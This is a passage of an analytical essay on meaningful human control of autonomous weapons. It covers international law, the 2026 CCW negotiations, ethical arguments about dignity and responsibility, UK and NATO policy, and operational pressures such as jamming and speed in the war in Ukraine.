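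The ICRC weakens its case by mixing this kind of argument with claims about what machines can do. For instance, it writes that only people can reliably assess the context of a possible surrender, which better machines could prove wrong. The claim that users do not know the exact target, time and place is safer because it holds for any autonomous weapon. It supports stricter limits as the user's uncertainty grows, but not a fixed amount of human involvement for every weapon, so those who expect technology to loosen the limits are partly right on this point.

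### Legal review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A favourable review does not make every later use lawful, because the review covers the weapon's normal or expected uses, while a commander has to assess a particular attack in the circumstances at the time.

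Like commanders, reviewers must predict how a weapon will behave, but they must do so earlier and with less information about where it will operate. The ICRC says they must be able to understand the weapon well enough to anticipate what it will do. They must also review it again if a modification alters its function or effects. If machine learning lets a weapon change how it selects targets during a mission, it may no longer behave like the weapon the reviewers approved. An armed force could prevent this by freezing the software before each mission and testing every update, but it could not then adapt as quickly to an enemy's tricks.

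It can also be hard to tell what counts as the weapon. In September 2026 the experts' group under the CCW adopted a report that defines a lethal autonomous weapon system to cover any weapons and technical parts that are "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the lawyer Aurel Sari (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), examines the change. The old wording would have excluded a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it, but the new wording might include it.

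Sari is more concerned about networks in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere confirms it and whichever launcher is nearest fires. The combination may differ for every strike, and it may not be possible to list its parts beforehand. The report's definition also depends on what a system is "capable" of doing. Sari argues that, read literally, this could make ordinary sensors and computers parts of a weapon system and subject them to legal review, and it is unclear whether the governments intended this. The chair of the group maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. If the meaning did change, reviewers could face far more work, but they would also be less likely to approve a launcher without examining the software that chooses its targets.

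The ICRC considers reviews essential but insufficient. States conduct their own, and they disagree about which limits the existing law imposes.

### Accountability for unlawful strikes

An autonomous weapon cannot stand trial or pay compensation, so the law has to hold people and states responsible for what it does. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and a victim's government need not prove that a particular soldier meant to break the law. But to convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness.

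Because of this difference, there may be no individual who can be convicted for a strike. Suppose a commander activates a weapon after careful tests and precautions, and it unexpectedly destroys a bus. The commander may have committed no crime. The same would be true if a conventional missile malfunctioned, so the absence of a guilty person does not always mean that the law has failed. It is more worrying when several people each knew part of the risk. For example, the developer may have known that the software confused buses with troop carriers, and the commander may have known that buses used the road, but neither told the other. The state would still be responsible for an unlawful strike, but a prosecutor might be unable to prove that any one person knew enough to be convicted.

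Limits on the weapon help investigators establish responsibility, because somebody has to set them. If a commander must specify the area, duration and targets before activation, investigators can ask why the commander chose those limits and what they knew at the time. The ICRC's view that the attack begins at activation also makes it easier to identify the person who launched it.

The December 2025 draft text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) provides that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine and that individuals must remain accountable within a chain of human command. It also requires states to have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law. The draft recommends understandable controls, clear instructions and training, which would help users avoid mistakes and make it harder for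 them to claim afterwards that they had not understood the weapon. Moral responsibility is a separate matter, because a court can acquit someone who still deserves blame.

### What the UN draft required

The same draft makes almost the same legal argument for human control as the ICRC. It says people need to exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. It would prohibit using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It would also require a person to assess the legal obligations, with particular attention to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

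The draft was nevertheless weaker than the treaty the ICRC wants:

| Subject | ICRC's proposed treaty | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Complete ban | No express ban |
| Objects as targets | Only objects that are military by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where civilians are absent | States should keep operations within a defined perimeter to reduce the risk to civilians |
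| Intervention | Supervision and timely deactivation as far as feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralisation | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |

The draft also introduced its list of practical measures with "should", a word that normally signals a recommendation. The general prohibitions were firmer, but most restated existing law. A government that already believed it was complying with that law could have accepted them without changing much.

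The experts revised the text again before adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to the preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he called the agreed elements "a monumental result" and listed a requirement of control and human judgment among them. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch also criticized the deletions in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

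According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Turkey also read each "must" in the text as referring only to obligations that a state already had. This reading leaves the legal argument roughly where it was. "Control and human judgment" implies strict limits if existing law requires them, as the ICRC believes, but a government that thinks existing law permits much more autonomy can use the same phrase.

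### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist, it instead gave the experts' group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate an international instrument". Governments will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The new task goes somewhat further than the group's previous one, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument", because the experts may now draft the instrument itself.

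Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Jurist reports that most participating governments thought the existing laws of war had not been designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law covers the weapons. At the earlier preparatory meeting, China had supported further development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, while Britain had wanted to preserve the experts' consensus.

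Support for a treaty was broad, but the published figures measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that all 98 wanted a treaty. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a weaker commitment. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a lower figure for a narrower question, whether the experts' text was a suitable basis for negotiations. Whatever the count, supporters could not outvote opponents, because the convention decides by consensus.

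Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The title of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is a fair description of the result. Governments that oppose a treaty can now help write the text without agreeing to be bound by it, and the consensus rule will still let them block a binding protocol when the drafting ends.

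## Ethical reasons: responsibility, dignity and stated commitments

Ethical arguments for human control concern either results, chiefly harm to civilians, or how people decide to kill. Boulanin and colleagues also drew this distinction. Many campaigners care about both, but evidence about how weapons perform can refute only the arguments about results.

There is little evidence so far on whether human control reduces harm. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. They also describe an American strike on a school in Iran. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and the people overseeing it missed the error.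 A person might have stopped the drone, but human oversight did not prevent the strike on the school, so researchers would have to compare error rates in similar conditions to find out whether control reduces harm.

Soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or bent on revenge sometimes commit crimes that a machine would have no motive to commit, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested early in the debate that autonomous weapons might one day follow the law better than people do. But machines make mistakes that people would not. In tests, researchers have caused image-recognition software to label a school bus an ostrich and a turtle a rifle. A weapon could have a better overall record than soldiers and still make some mistakes that any soldier would have avoided.

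Some critics also fear that governments will start wars more readily if they can send machines in place of soldiers. That could happen however well the machines perform. But remotely controlled drones also keep their pilots out of danger, so this is an objection to remote warfare in general more than a reason to have a person decide on each strike.

### A weapon more lawful than soldiers

Suppose an army has a drone that hunts enemy infantry. Over several years, soldiers doing the same work have wrongly killed ten civilians or surrendering fighters for every four that the drone has killed. When the army lets an operator overrule the drone, the drone's figure rises from four to seven because operators sometimes order attacks that it would not have made. If the army cares only about avoiding wrongful deaths, it should remove the operator, so keeping the operator requires another reason strong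 enough to justify the three extra deaths.

Some writers support human control because they believe that only a moral agent, a being that can understand moral reasons and act on them, should decide to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro, for example, has argued that people cannot delegate justice to automated processes. But the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) point out in *Programmed to Obey* that moral agents programmed an AI-enabled drone and sent it out. It is not obvious why their decision should count for less than that of a soldier at the front, who may only be firing at coordinates sent by a distant command centre.

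A defender of the agency argument can reply that the people who sent out the drone chose only a kind of target, whereas a soldier chooses a particular man at a particular time and place. But gunners who shell an enemy trench do not choose a particular man either, and few people think the shelling is wrong for that reason. The argument still supports a more modest demand, that somebody make a decision narrow enough to be about these particular enemies. An officer could meet that demand by confining the drone to one trench for ten minutes, without approving each shot.

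Others want a person involved so that somebody is morally responsible for each death, whether or not a court could convict anyone. They argue that accepting the risk that the drone will kill the wrong people does not make the officer who releases it responsible for every such death. On this view, nobody deserves blame for a mistake they could not have foreseen, such as the drone taking a crutch for a rifle.

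Suppose all four of the drone's wrongful killings were like that. Bringing back the operator might mean that somebody was to blame for more of the deaths, but there would be seven deaths instead of four, and it is hard to believe that the victims would prefer this. The army can do more for responsibility by making sure, before the drone is used, that someone understands its weaknesses and accepts the risk of using it. Adding an operator who takes the blame but can't change anything wouldn't help either.

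According to the argument from dignity, a machine treats the person it kills as an object because it cannot understand what a human life is worth. Critics answer that an artillery shell cannot understand this either, and that a soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that the relationship between the people involved is what matters. He argues that even enemies have to acknowledge each other as persons, and that nobody has decided that a particular person should die when a weapon selects its own target.

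The argument from dignity does not depend on performance, so the drone's good record does not weaken it. But artillery raises the same problem for it as for the argument from agency, and the extra people whom the operator's mistakes would kill have dignity too. Anyone who relies on dignity has to explain why the way an enemy soldier dies matters more than whether three other people die. Someone who believes in an absolute ban on machine killing would say that the number of deaths is irrelevant. Anyone less certain will probably find that dignity is a reason for human control but not always a sufficient one.

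### Restraint that the law does not demand

Shany and Shereshevsky object to using autonomous weapons without a person who can intervene in the attack, even if the weapons follow the law of war at least as well as people do. Their reason, which they think the usual arguments miss, is that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to.

They borrow an example that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have fired but didn't. He admitted to being a poor shot, but he also felt that a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer collected several such cases, in which soldiers spared an enemy they found bathing or smoking.

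Writers often take these stories as evidence for the value of compassion. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count the ones who murder civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by basing their argument on the soldier's ability to choose, whether he or she holds fire out of pity or on a whim. They argue that once a machine replaces the soldier, neither the people who deploy it nor the people it attacks can reasonably believe that things might go differently. They connect this to dignity because they see the belief that one's fate is not already decided as part of a dignified life.

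The point about fate seems weak. An infantryman under bombardment has no hope that the gunners will see him and spare him, and someone hiding from a drone does not know whether it will find him. The point about permission is much stronger. If soldiers typically spare one lawful target in five, a drone that attacks every lawful target it finds will kill a hundred people where soldiers would have killed eighty. The twenty extra deaths are all lawful, so they would not count against the drone in a comparison of how well it and the soldiers obey the law.

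This also changes the count of deaths in the thought experiment. The operator who overrules the drone causes three more wrongful deaths, but may spare more than three enemy soldiers whom the drone would lawfully have killed. Shany and Shereshevsky present their argument as independent of results, yet part of its appeal surely comes from the lives spared. But human choice in battle mainly helps enemy combatants, while its abuses mostly hurt civilians and people who have surrendered, whom the law protects more.

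The best reply is that an army could build restraint into the weapon, as Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge. A commander could order the drone not to attack anyone who is bathing or running away half-dressed. That would also be a human choice, and it would protect every such soldier rather than only the few who happened to face someone like Orwell. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that it is unclear how far this would preserve agency, since the mercy would itself be part of the program, and that few states show signs of planning such restraints. The second answer is more persuasive, because commanders have little reason to give up lawful targets in advance, whereas soldiers sometimes do so without anyone's permission. It is also difficult to list beforehand everything that might make a person hesitate, and probably nobody would have thought to include the trousers in Orwell's case.

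Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon that dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering could outweigh their argument. They say only that the argument raises the standard such a weapon has to meet.

Human involvement does not ensure restraint if the person has no time to hesitate. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites an American think tank's estimate that one AI targeting system could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The article argues that such systems can erode moral restraint, contrary to the claim that they will make war more humane.

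Turning the case for choice into law would be difficult. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support for it in the Martens Clause and more in human rights law, but they warn that states may ignore duties that lawyers derive from general principles. The ICRC's 2009 guidance relied on such principles to argue that armed forces should use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, but key states and commentators largely rejected it.

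### Tracking, tracing and three human roles

In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published a theory of meaningful human control. They tried to define what control has to achieve without deciding in advance where in the system the person must be. They started from an existing account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. They then set two conditions for human control of a system such as a weapon.

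The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and people must be able to verify that it does. These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. If an ambulance drives into the area, the drone tracks a reason its users care about if it holds its fire, but fails to do so if it fires because it detects only engine heat.

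The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system properly understand it and the moral stakes, so that others can trace what it does back to that person. Suppose the drone destroys the ambulance. If investigators found an officer who knew that the drone relied on engine heat and that ambulances used the road, but sent it out anyway, they would have traced the strike to someone who understood what could happen. They could not do this if everyone in the unit had assumed that the drone simply finds the enemy.

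A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. The drone in the thought experiment might track moral reasons better than most soldiers do, even if nobody in the army understands how it works or when it might fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons were likely to fail the tracking condition, because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the morally important features of their surroundings. Better machines could undermine that conclusion, but the tracing condition would still apply because it concerns what people understand.

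The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that people control many devices that track no moral reasons. His example is an office thermostat. A colleague with a medical condition who could fall ill in a cold room comes to a meeting, but the thermostat keeps cooling the room to its owner's preferred temperature. Even if the owner could change the setting only early that morning, Wood thinks the owner controlled the thermostat and failed the colleague in some other way, perhaps by forgetting.

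Wood is right about the ordinary meaning of "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that they were looking for the kind of control that is good enough when lives are at stake. Applying the tracking condition to the device alone may also be a mistake. An owner who remembers the colleague and warms the room beforehand has made the thermostat and its settings together respond to the right reason. An officer who sends the drone only where there are no ambulances has done much the same.

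The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini identify three jobs that people should do in controlling AI-enabled weapons. A weapon like Israel's Harpy NG, which circles over an area for up to nine hours searching for enemy radars to destroy, can illustrate all three.

- As a *fail-safe actor*, a person prevents the weapon's errors from killing civilians unlawfully. For instance, an operator learns that the enemy has parked a mobile radar beside a hospital, and calls off the attack.
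- As an *accountability attractor*, a person is in a position to be held responsible if the weapon commits what would be a war crime. An officer who approved nine hours over a city, knowing that the enemy moved its radars around, could not plausibly blame the machine.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, a person makes sure that a human being has decided on the deaths. Before the weapon strikes, an officer considers the crew as well as the radar, and decides whether they should die.

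Of the operator's three jobs, only catching errors is valued for its results, since the other two concern process. The operator in the thought experiment is bad at catching errors, because overruling the drone leads to more wrongful deaths, but could still do the other two jobs. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to do all three. By default, a person would choose the targets, perhaps from a list that software suggests. Machines could do more only where states had agreed on an exception, such as a missile defence system with a supervisor who can override it. This cautious policy would rule out some uses of the Harpy that the law of war may allow.

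### Wood's critique of control over each attack

Wood thinks much of the campaign for meaningful human control amounts to a "ban in disguise" because it demands control over individual attacks, which he takes to mean that a person must approve or supervise each one. Weapons that operate without supervision could never satisfy this demand. He argues that it would also rule out many of the automatic defences that have protected ships and vehicles for decades, and even some ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads over an area.

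In Wood's view, people can exercise meaningful control in advance. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They can also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before it fires. Each limit rules out some possible errors, and the weapon becomes what he calls "will-extending", a means of carrying out a decision its user has already made.

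Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which people rely on in place of their own judgement. His main example is AI decision support. An analyst who defers to a list of recommended targets may formally approve every strike without deciding anything, so Wood thinks such software can be morally more dangerous than a weapon that fires by itself. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important advantage in decision support, because a person who has to approve a strike can also refuse it. Both seem right about different users. An analyst who could refuse but never does still has the choice that Shany and Shereshevsky value, but is no longer exercising the judgement that Wood values.

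Wood's charge of a disguised ban is only partly fair, since, as he acknowledges, some of the groups he criticises also call for a ban openly. Article 36 also accepted from the start that one attack might include several objects, and Heather Roff, who helped develop its idea of meaningful human control, has denied that the idea was ever about direct physical control of weapons. Wood's argument works best against people who assume that control requires someone to be watching.

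Wood's own standard may be too easy to meet. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. If so, a person can have meaningful control and still be extremely reckless, and a rule that required only such control would prevent very little. Elsewhere he also requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. He assumes that governments act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning after deployment. With those conditions, his position is close to the ICRC's insistence on strict limits, at least for weapons aimed at vehicles.

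Setting limits in advance also does not answer Shany and Shereshevsky's objection. Suppose an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and the weapon does exactly that. It has extended the officer's will as it stood at launch. The officer might have felt differently on seeing one of the crews, but the weapon could not have taken that into account. Wood shows, importantly, that soldiers can remain responsible for a weapon they do not supervise, but they still lose the freedom to reconsider the attack once it is under way.

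### Ethics as a promise

An armed force has to decide what to build while philosophers still disagree. It can adopt an ethical commitment that its staff must follow whether or not they find the argument behind it convincing. Britain's main commitment is in the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. The paper says this could mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, as with a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles.

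The ministry also declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It seems to have meant weapons without any context-appropriate human involvement, so the declaration would not cover a weapon that selects its own targets within limits set by an officer.

Five ethical principles accompany the policy: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They draw on both results and process. The ministry wrote that people must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI because they are "unique moral agents", and that everyone a system affects deserves respect, including the targets of military action. It also wrote that there could be a strong ethical case for using AI where this led to a better outcome. The policy does not guarantee that a person will have a last chance to hold fire, so the ministry could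 probably approve the drone from the thought experiment, provided an officer set its limits and answered for its use.

Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* says the wording "could mean almost anything" because the ministry did not explain how it would judge which involvement was appropriate. Richard Moyes, who heads Article 36, sat on the panel that advised the ministry on its ethical principles, but the panel had no part in the policy on autonomous weapons.

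NATO has promised less about the human role in an attack. It adopted its principles of responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024, according to The Cove, a website of the Australian Army. The principles commit the allies to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to clear human responsibility. The governability principle also calls for suitable interaction between people and machines and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of the principles requires a person to choose or approve a target, so allies could differ on whether to demand such approval for their own weapons.

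These commitments affect designers because the Ministry of Defence buys their systems. No treaty on the law of war requires a software supplier to make a drone's outputs easy for an officer to check, but the ministry has said that it must be able to audit either its AI systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy the people responsible for them, and that designers must explicitly provide ways of understanding a system. It has also told its duty holders, the senior people who answer for risks to life, not to accept a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risks. A supplier who cannot show who is responsible for each part, including parts made by other companies, may therefore lose the sale even if the weapon is lawful.

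The Ministry of Defence turned the policy into internal rules in November 2024 with *JSP 936 Part 1*. *JSP 936* describes the ministry's policy as grounded in "meaningful human control", which people exercise through involvement suited to the context. The ministry expects that developers can adapt any concept to achieve this, by changing either the system or the wider arrangement of people and equipment around it, and accepts that doing so may affect the system's performance. So a team that finds its drone too fast for anyone to follow should redesign the drone or change how people use it, and cannot simply report that control was impractical.

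The Ministry of Defence mostly checks its own compliance. Each of its main branches has an officer responsible for carrying out the ethical policy, and the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) assesses the department's progress. The ethics panel could advise but had no formal power to make decisions. Its December 2025 meeting was its first since February, according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

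Britain's 2022 promise was still official policy in mid-2026. But the Financial Times, quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026), reported that some officials wanted to make human involvement optional because drone warfare was advancing so quickly. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, indicated that machines might make targeting decisions on their own in exceptional circumstances. On 30 June the government published a Defence Investment Plan under which at least some future weapons will strike without a person authorising each attack, according to *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026), an article on the aviation website MiGFlug. Cole and Wilkinson want the new government, which took office later that summer, to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it deploys military AI.

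The weapons in the investment plan do not necessarily break the 2022 promise, because the ministry has always counted limits set in advance as a form of human involvement. Making human involvement optional would break the promise, but the government could make that change by publishing a new policy, without amending any law or consulting another state.

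## Operational reasons: performance, safety and the commander's intent

An army with no legal duties and no interest in ethics would still want people involved in using its AI-enabled weapons, because weapons that hit the wrong things waste ammunition and kill friendly soldiers. But it would want less human involvement wherever people slowed a weapon down or relied on a radio link that the enemy could jam. Recent wars have strengthened the reasons both for involving people and for limiting their involvement.

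### What people contribute

People can catch mistakes that a machine cannot detect. Image-recognition software often attaches a confidence score to each label, but the score can be high even when the label is wrong, especially if the object is unlike anything in the training data. A person can check the label against other knowledge. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no better view of the missile fields than the satellites did, but he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. Petrov later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty, so he could easily have decided otherwise.

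People also help protect their own side from mistaken attacks. Aircraft carry transponders that identify them as friendly, but these can fail, and most soldiers and small drones have none. An officer may have heard on the radio that a patrol is returning early by a different road, which the weapon's sensors could not detect. Such knowledge helps only if the officer has it and uses it. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American fighter jet over the Red Sea for an incoming missile and decided to fire, shooting it down. Both aviators ejected and survived.

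An enemy who knows how a weapon recognises targets will try to fool it. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which American marines spent six days walking around a sensor so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box. The engineers could have retrained the software on somersaults and boxes, but the marines would then have tried something else. People usually adapt to a new trick faster than a development team can collect data on it.

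Finally, human involvement keeps each strike in line with the purpose of the operation. Armies set out this purpose in the "commander's intent", a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end. Subordinates use it to decide what to do when the plan no longer fits events. Suppose an army's tanks are running out of fuel and it hopes to capture enemy fuel trucks the next day. A sergeant who knew the intent would leave the trucks alone, but a weapon with a target profile for fuel trucks would attack every one it found.

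Strategy can rule out strikes that commanders believe to be lawful. In February 1991, American aircraft bombed a bunker in Baghdad that planners had identified as a command post, killing hundreds of civilians sheltering inside. American officials continued to defend the choice of target, but another such strike would have been too politically damaging. Commanders sharply reduced attacks on central Baghdad, and the general in charge of the campaign, Norman Schwarzkopf, began reviewing proposed targets there himself. If a weapon had already been searching the city for command posts, someone would have had to recall it to apply the new restrictions.

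### Speed, jamming and scarce pilots

The oldest operational reason for less human involvement is reaction time. A missile that skims the sea at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre every second. A ship's radar can detect it only once it comes over the horizon, perhaps 28 kilometres away, which leaves the crew less than half a minute. A short-range gun like the Phalanx can hit the missile only in the last two seconds or so. Nobody can approve a shot in that time, so the crew must decide beforehand whether to leave the gun in automatic mode.

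In Ukraine, jamming has been a stronger motive for automation than speed. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by watching video from its camera, which requires a two-way radio link. The link tends to fail in the final few hundred metres, because the drone drops behind trees and buildings and because the enemy puts jammers near valuable targets. Ukrainian companies therefore sell modules that steer the drone for the last stage. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, the software tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame, and the drone keeps flying towards the vehicle after the pilot loses the video.

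Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that removing the need for a stable link and constant manual control raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If each drone succeeds independently with probability *p*, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones for one hit, which is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones.

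The pilot still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon system, but the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds. Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries the video and commands without radio. The cable can snag, and the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Removing the pilot is therefore only one way to deal with jamming.

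A drone that needs a pilot for its whole flight also occupies a trained person, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than a hundred operations. Typically, one drone scouted the route and two others dropped bombs. People set the target area, and the drones coordinated when each would strike and which would go next if one ran low on battery. One unit needed three people for a mission that would otherwise have taken nine.

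The number of incoming weapons also matters. Russia sent more than 800 drones and decoys against Ukraine in a single night that month. A defender who assigns a pilot to each interceptor will run out of pilots before the attacker runs out of drones. But the decoys are meant to waste the defender's ammunition, so the defender also needs a way to identify and ignore them.

American planners also expect to need large numbers of such weapons. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange",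 which means destroying things worth more than the weapons used against them. This adds a financial reason to the military ones, since a trained operator can cost more than a cheap drone.

### Do armed forces insist on weapons they can direct?

Some people take comfort in the thought that no commander wants an uncontrollable weapon. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the last revision of American policy on autonomous weapons, roughly agrees. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that he is not very worried about a further revision, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys.

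When British troops released chlorine gas at Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of it back over their own trenches. Armies came to rely more on gas shells, which gave them more control over where the gas went. More recently, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that the United States, as a matter of policy, fields some weapons as semi-autonomous although they are technically capable of full autonomy. The Pentagon has evidently kept people involved in some cases where it could have removed them.

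The use of final-stage guidance in Ukraine mostly fits the claim as well. The pilot gives up steering, but the drone is much more likely to hit the vehicle the pilot chose. If "directing" a weapon means getting it to do what its user wants, the pilot directs the drone better with the guidance module than without it.

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 shows how far an army may go to keep people involved when a mission matters enough. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and, according to President Volodymyr Zelensky, had a separate pilot for each. Autonomy was the backup, as Ukraine's security service said that drones could switch to AI and continue along a planned route if they lost their signal. It made sense to use so many pilots because the targets were bombers worth many millions of dollars each, and Ukraine could not easily repeat the surprise.

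The claim is much weaker for cheap weapons that search for their own targets. A commander can tolerate a drone that often picks the wrong object if it costs little and the wrong objects are all on the enemy's side of the front. When an autonomous Russian drone attack killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, the attackers may have lost nothing but the drone. Military self-interest is a good reason to expect controls that protect an army's own soldiers, but a much weaker reason to expect controls that protect civilians on the other side, unless their deaths have political consequences.

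Competition can also change what commanders will accept. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that developments in the technology could affect military operations and the future of war. An older edition of the same briefing records that some American military leaders thought they might be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if rivals did. Even leaders who would prefer a reliable weapon might judge that a less reliable one now is better than a well-tested one after the war.

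### Whether people and machines do better together

The largest test so far of Boardman and Butcher's assumption that people and machines do better together came from outside the military. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 370 measurements from 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023.

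For each measurement, the researchers compared the combination with either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. They expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. A negative number means the combination did worse than the better of the two.

| Group of results | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
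| Making decisions, such as classifying images | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as writing text | +0.19 |
| Tasks where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Tasks where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

The overall loss was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The gain in creative tasks was not distinguishable from zero, partly because only about a tenth of the measurements concerned such tasks. People with AI did clearly better than people without it (*g* = 0.64). So AI usually helped people, but they would often have got a better result by leaving the task to it.

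In one of the experiments, people classifying photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time on their own and the software 73 per cent, but together they were right 90 per cent of the time. In another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone did little better than chance, and the combination was right 69 per cent of the time. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the software, while people who are bad at it overrule the software when it is right.

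This counts against a simple version of effective control, because deciding whether a shape on a screen is a tank is the kind of decision task that produced performance losses. But in nearly all the experiments, the AI made a suggestion and a person gave the final answer. Very few divided the work in advance so that people and software each did the parts they were better at, as advocates of human-machine teams usually recommend. The software also predates today's much stronger models. Better software would probably outperform people on more tasks, and the combination did worst on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people.

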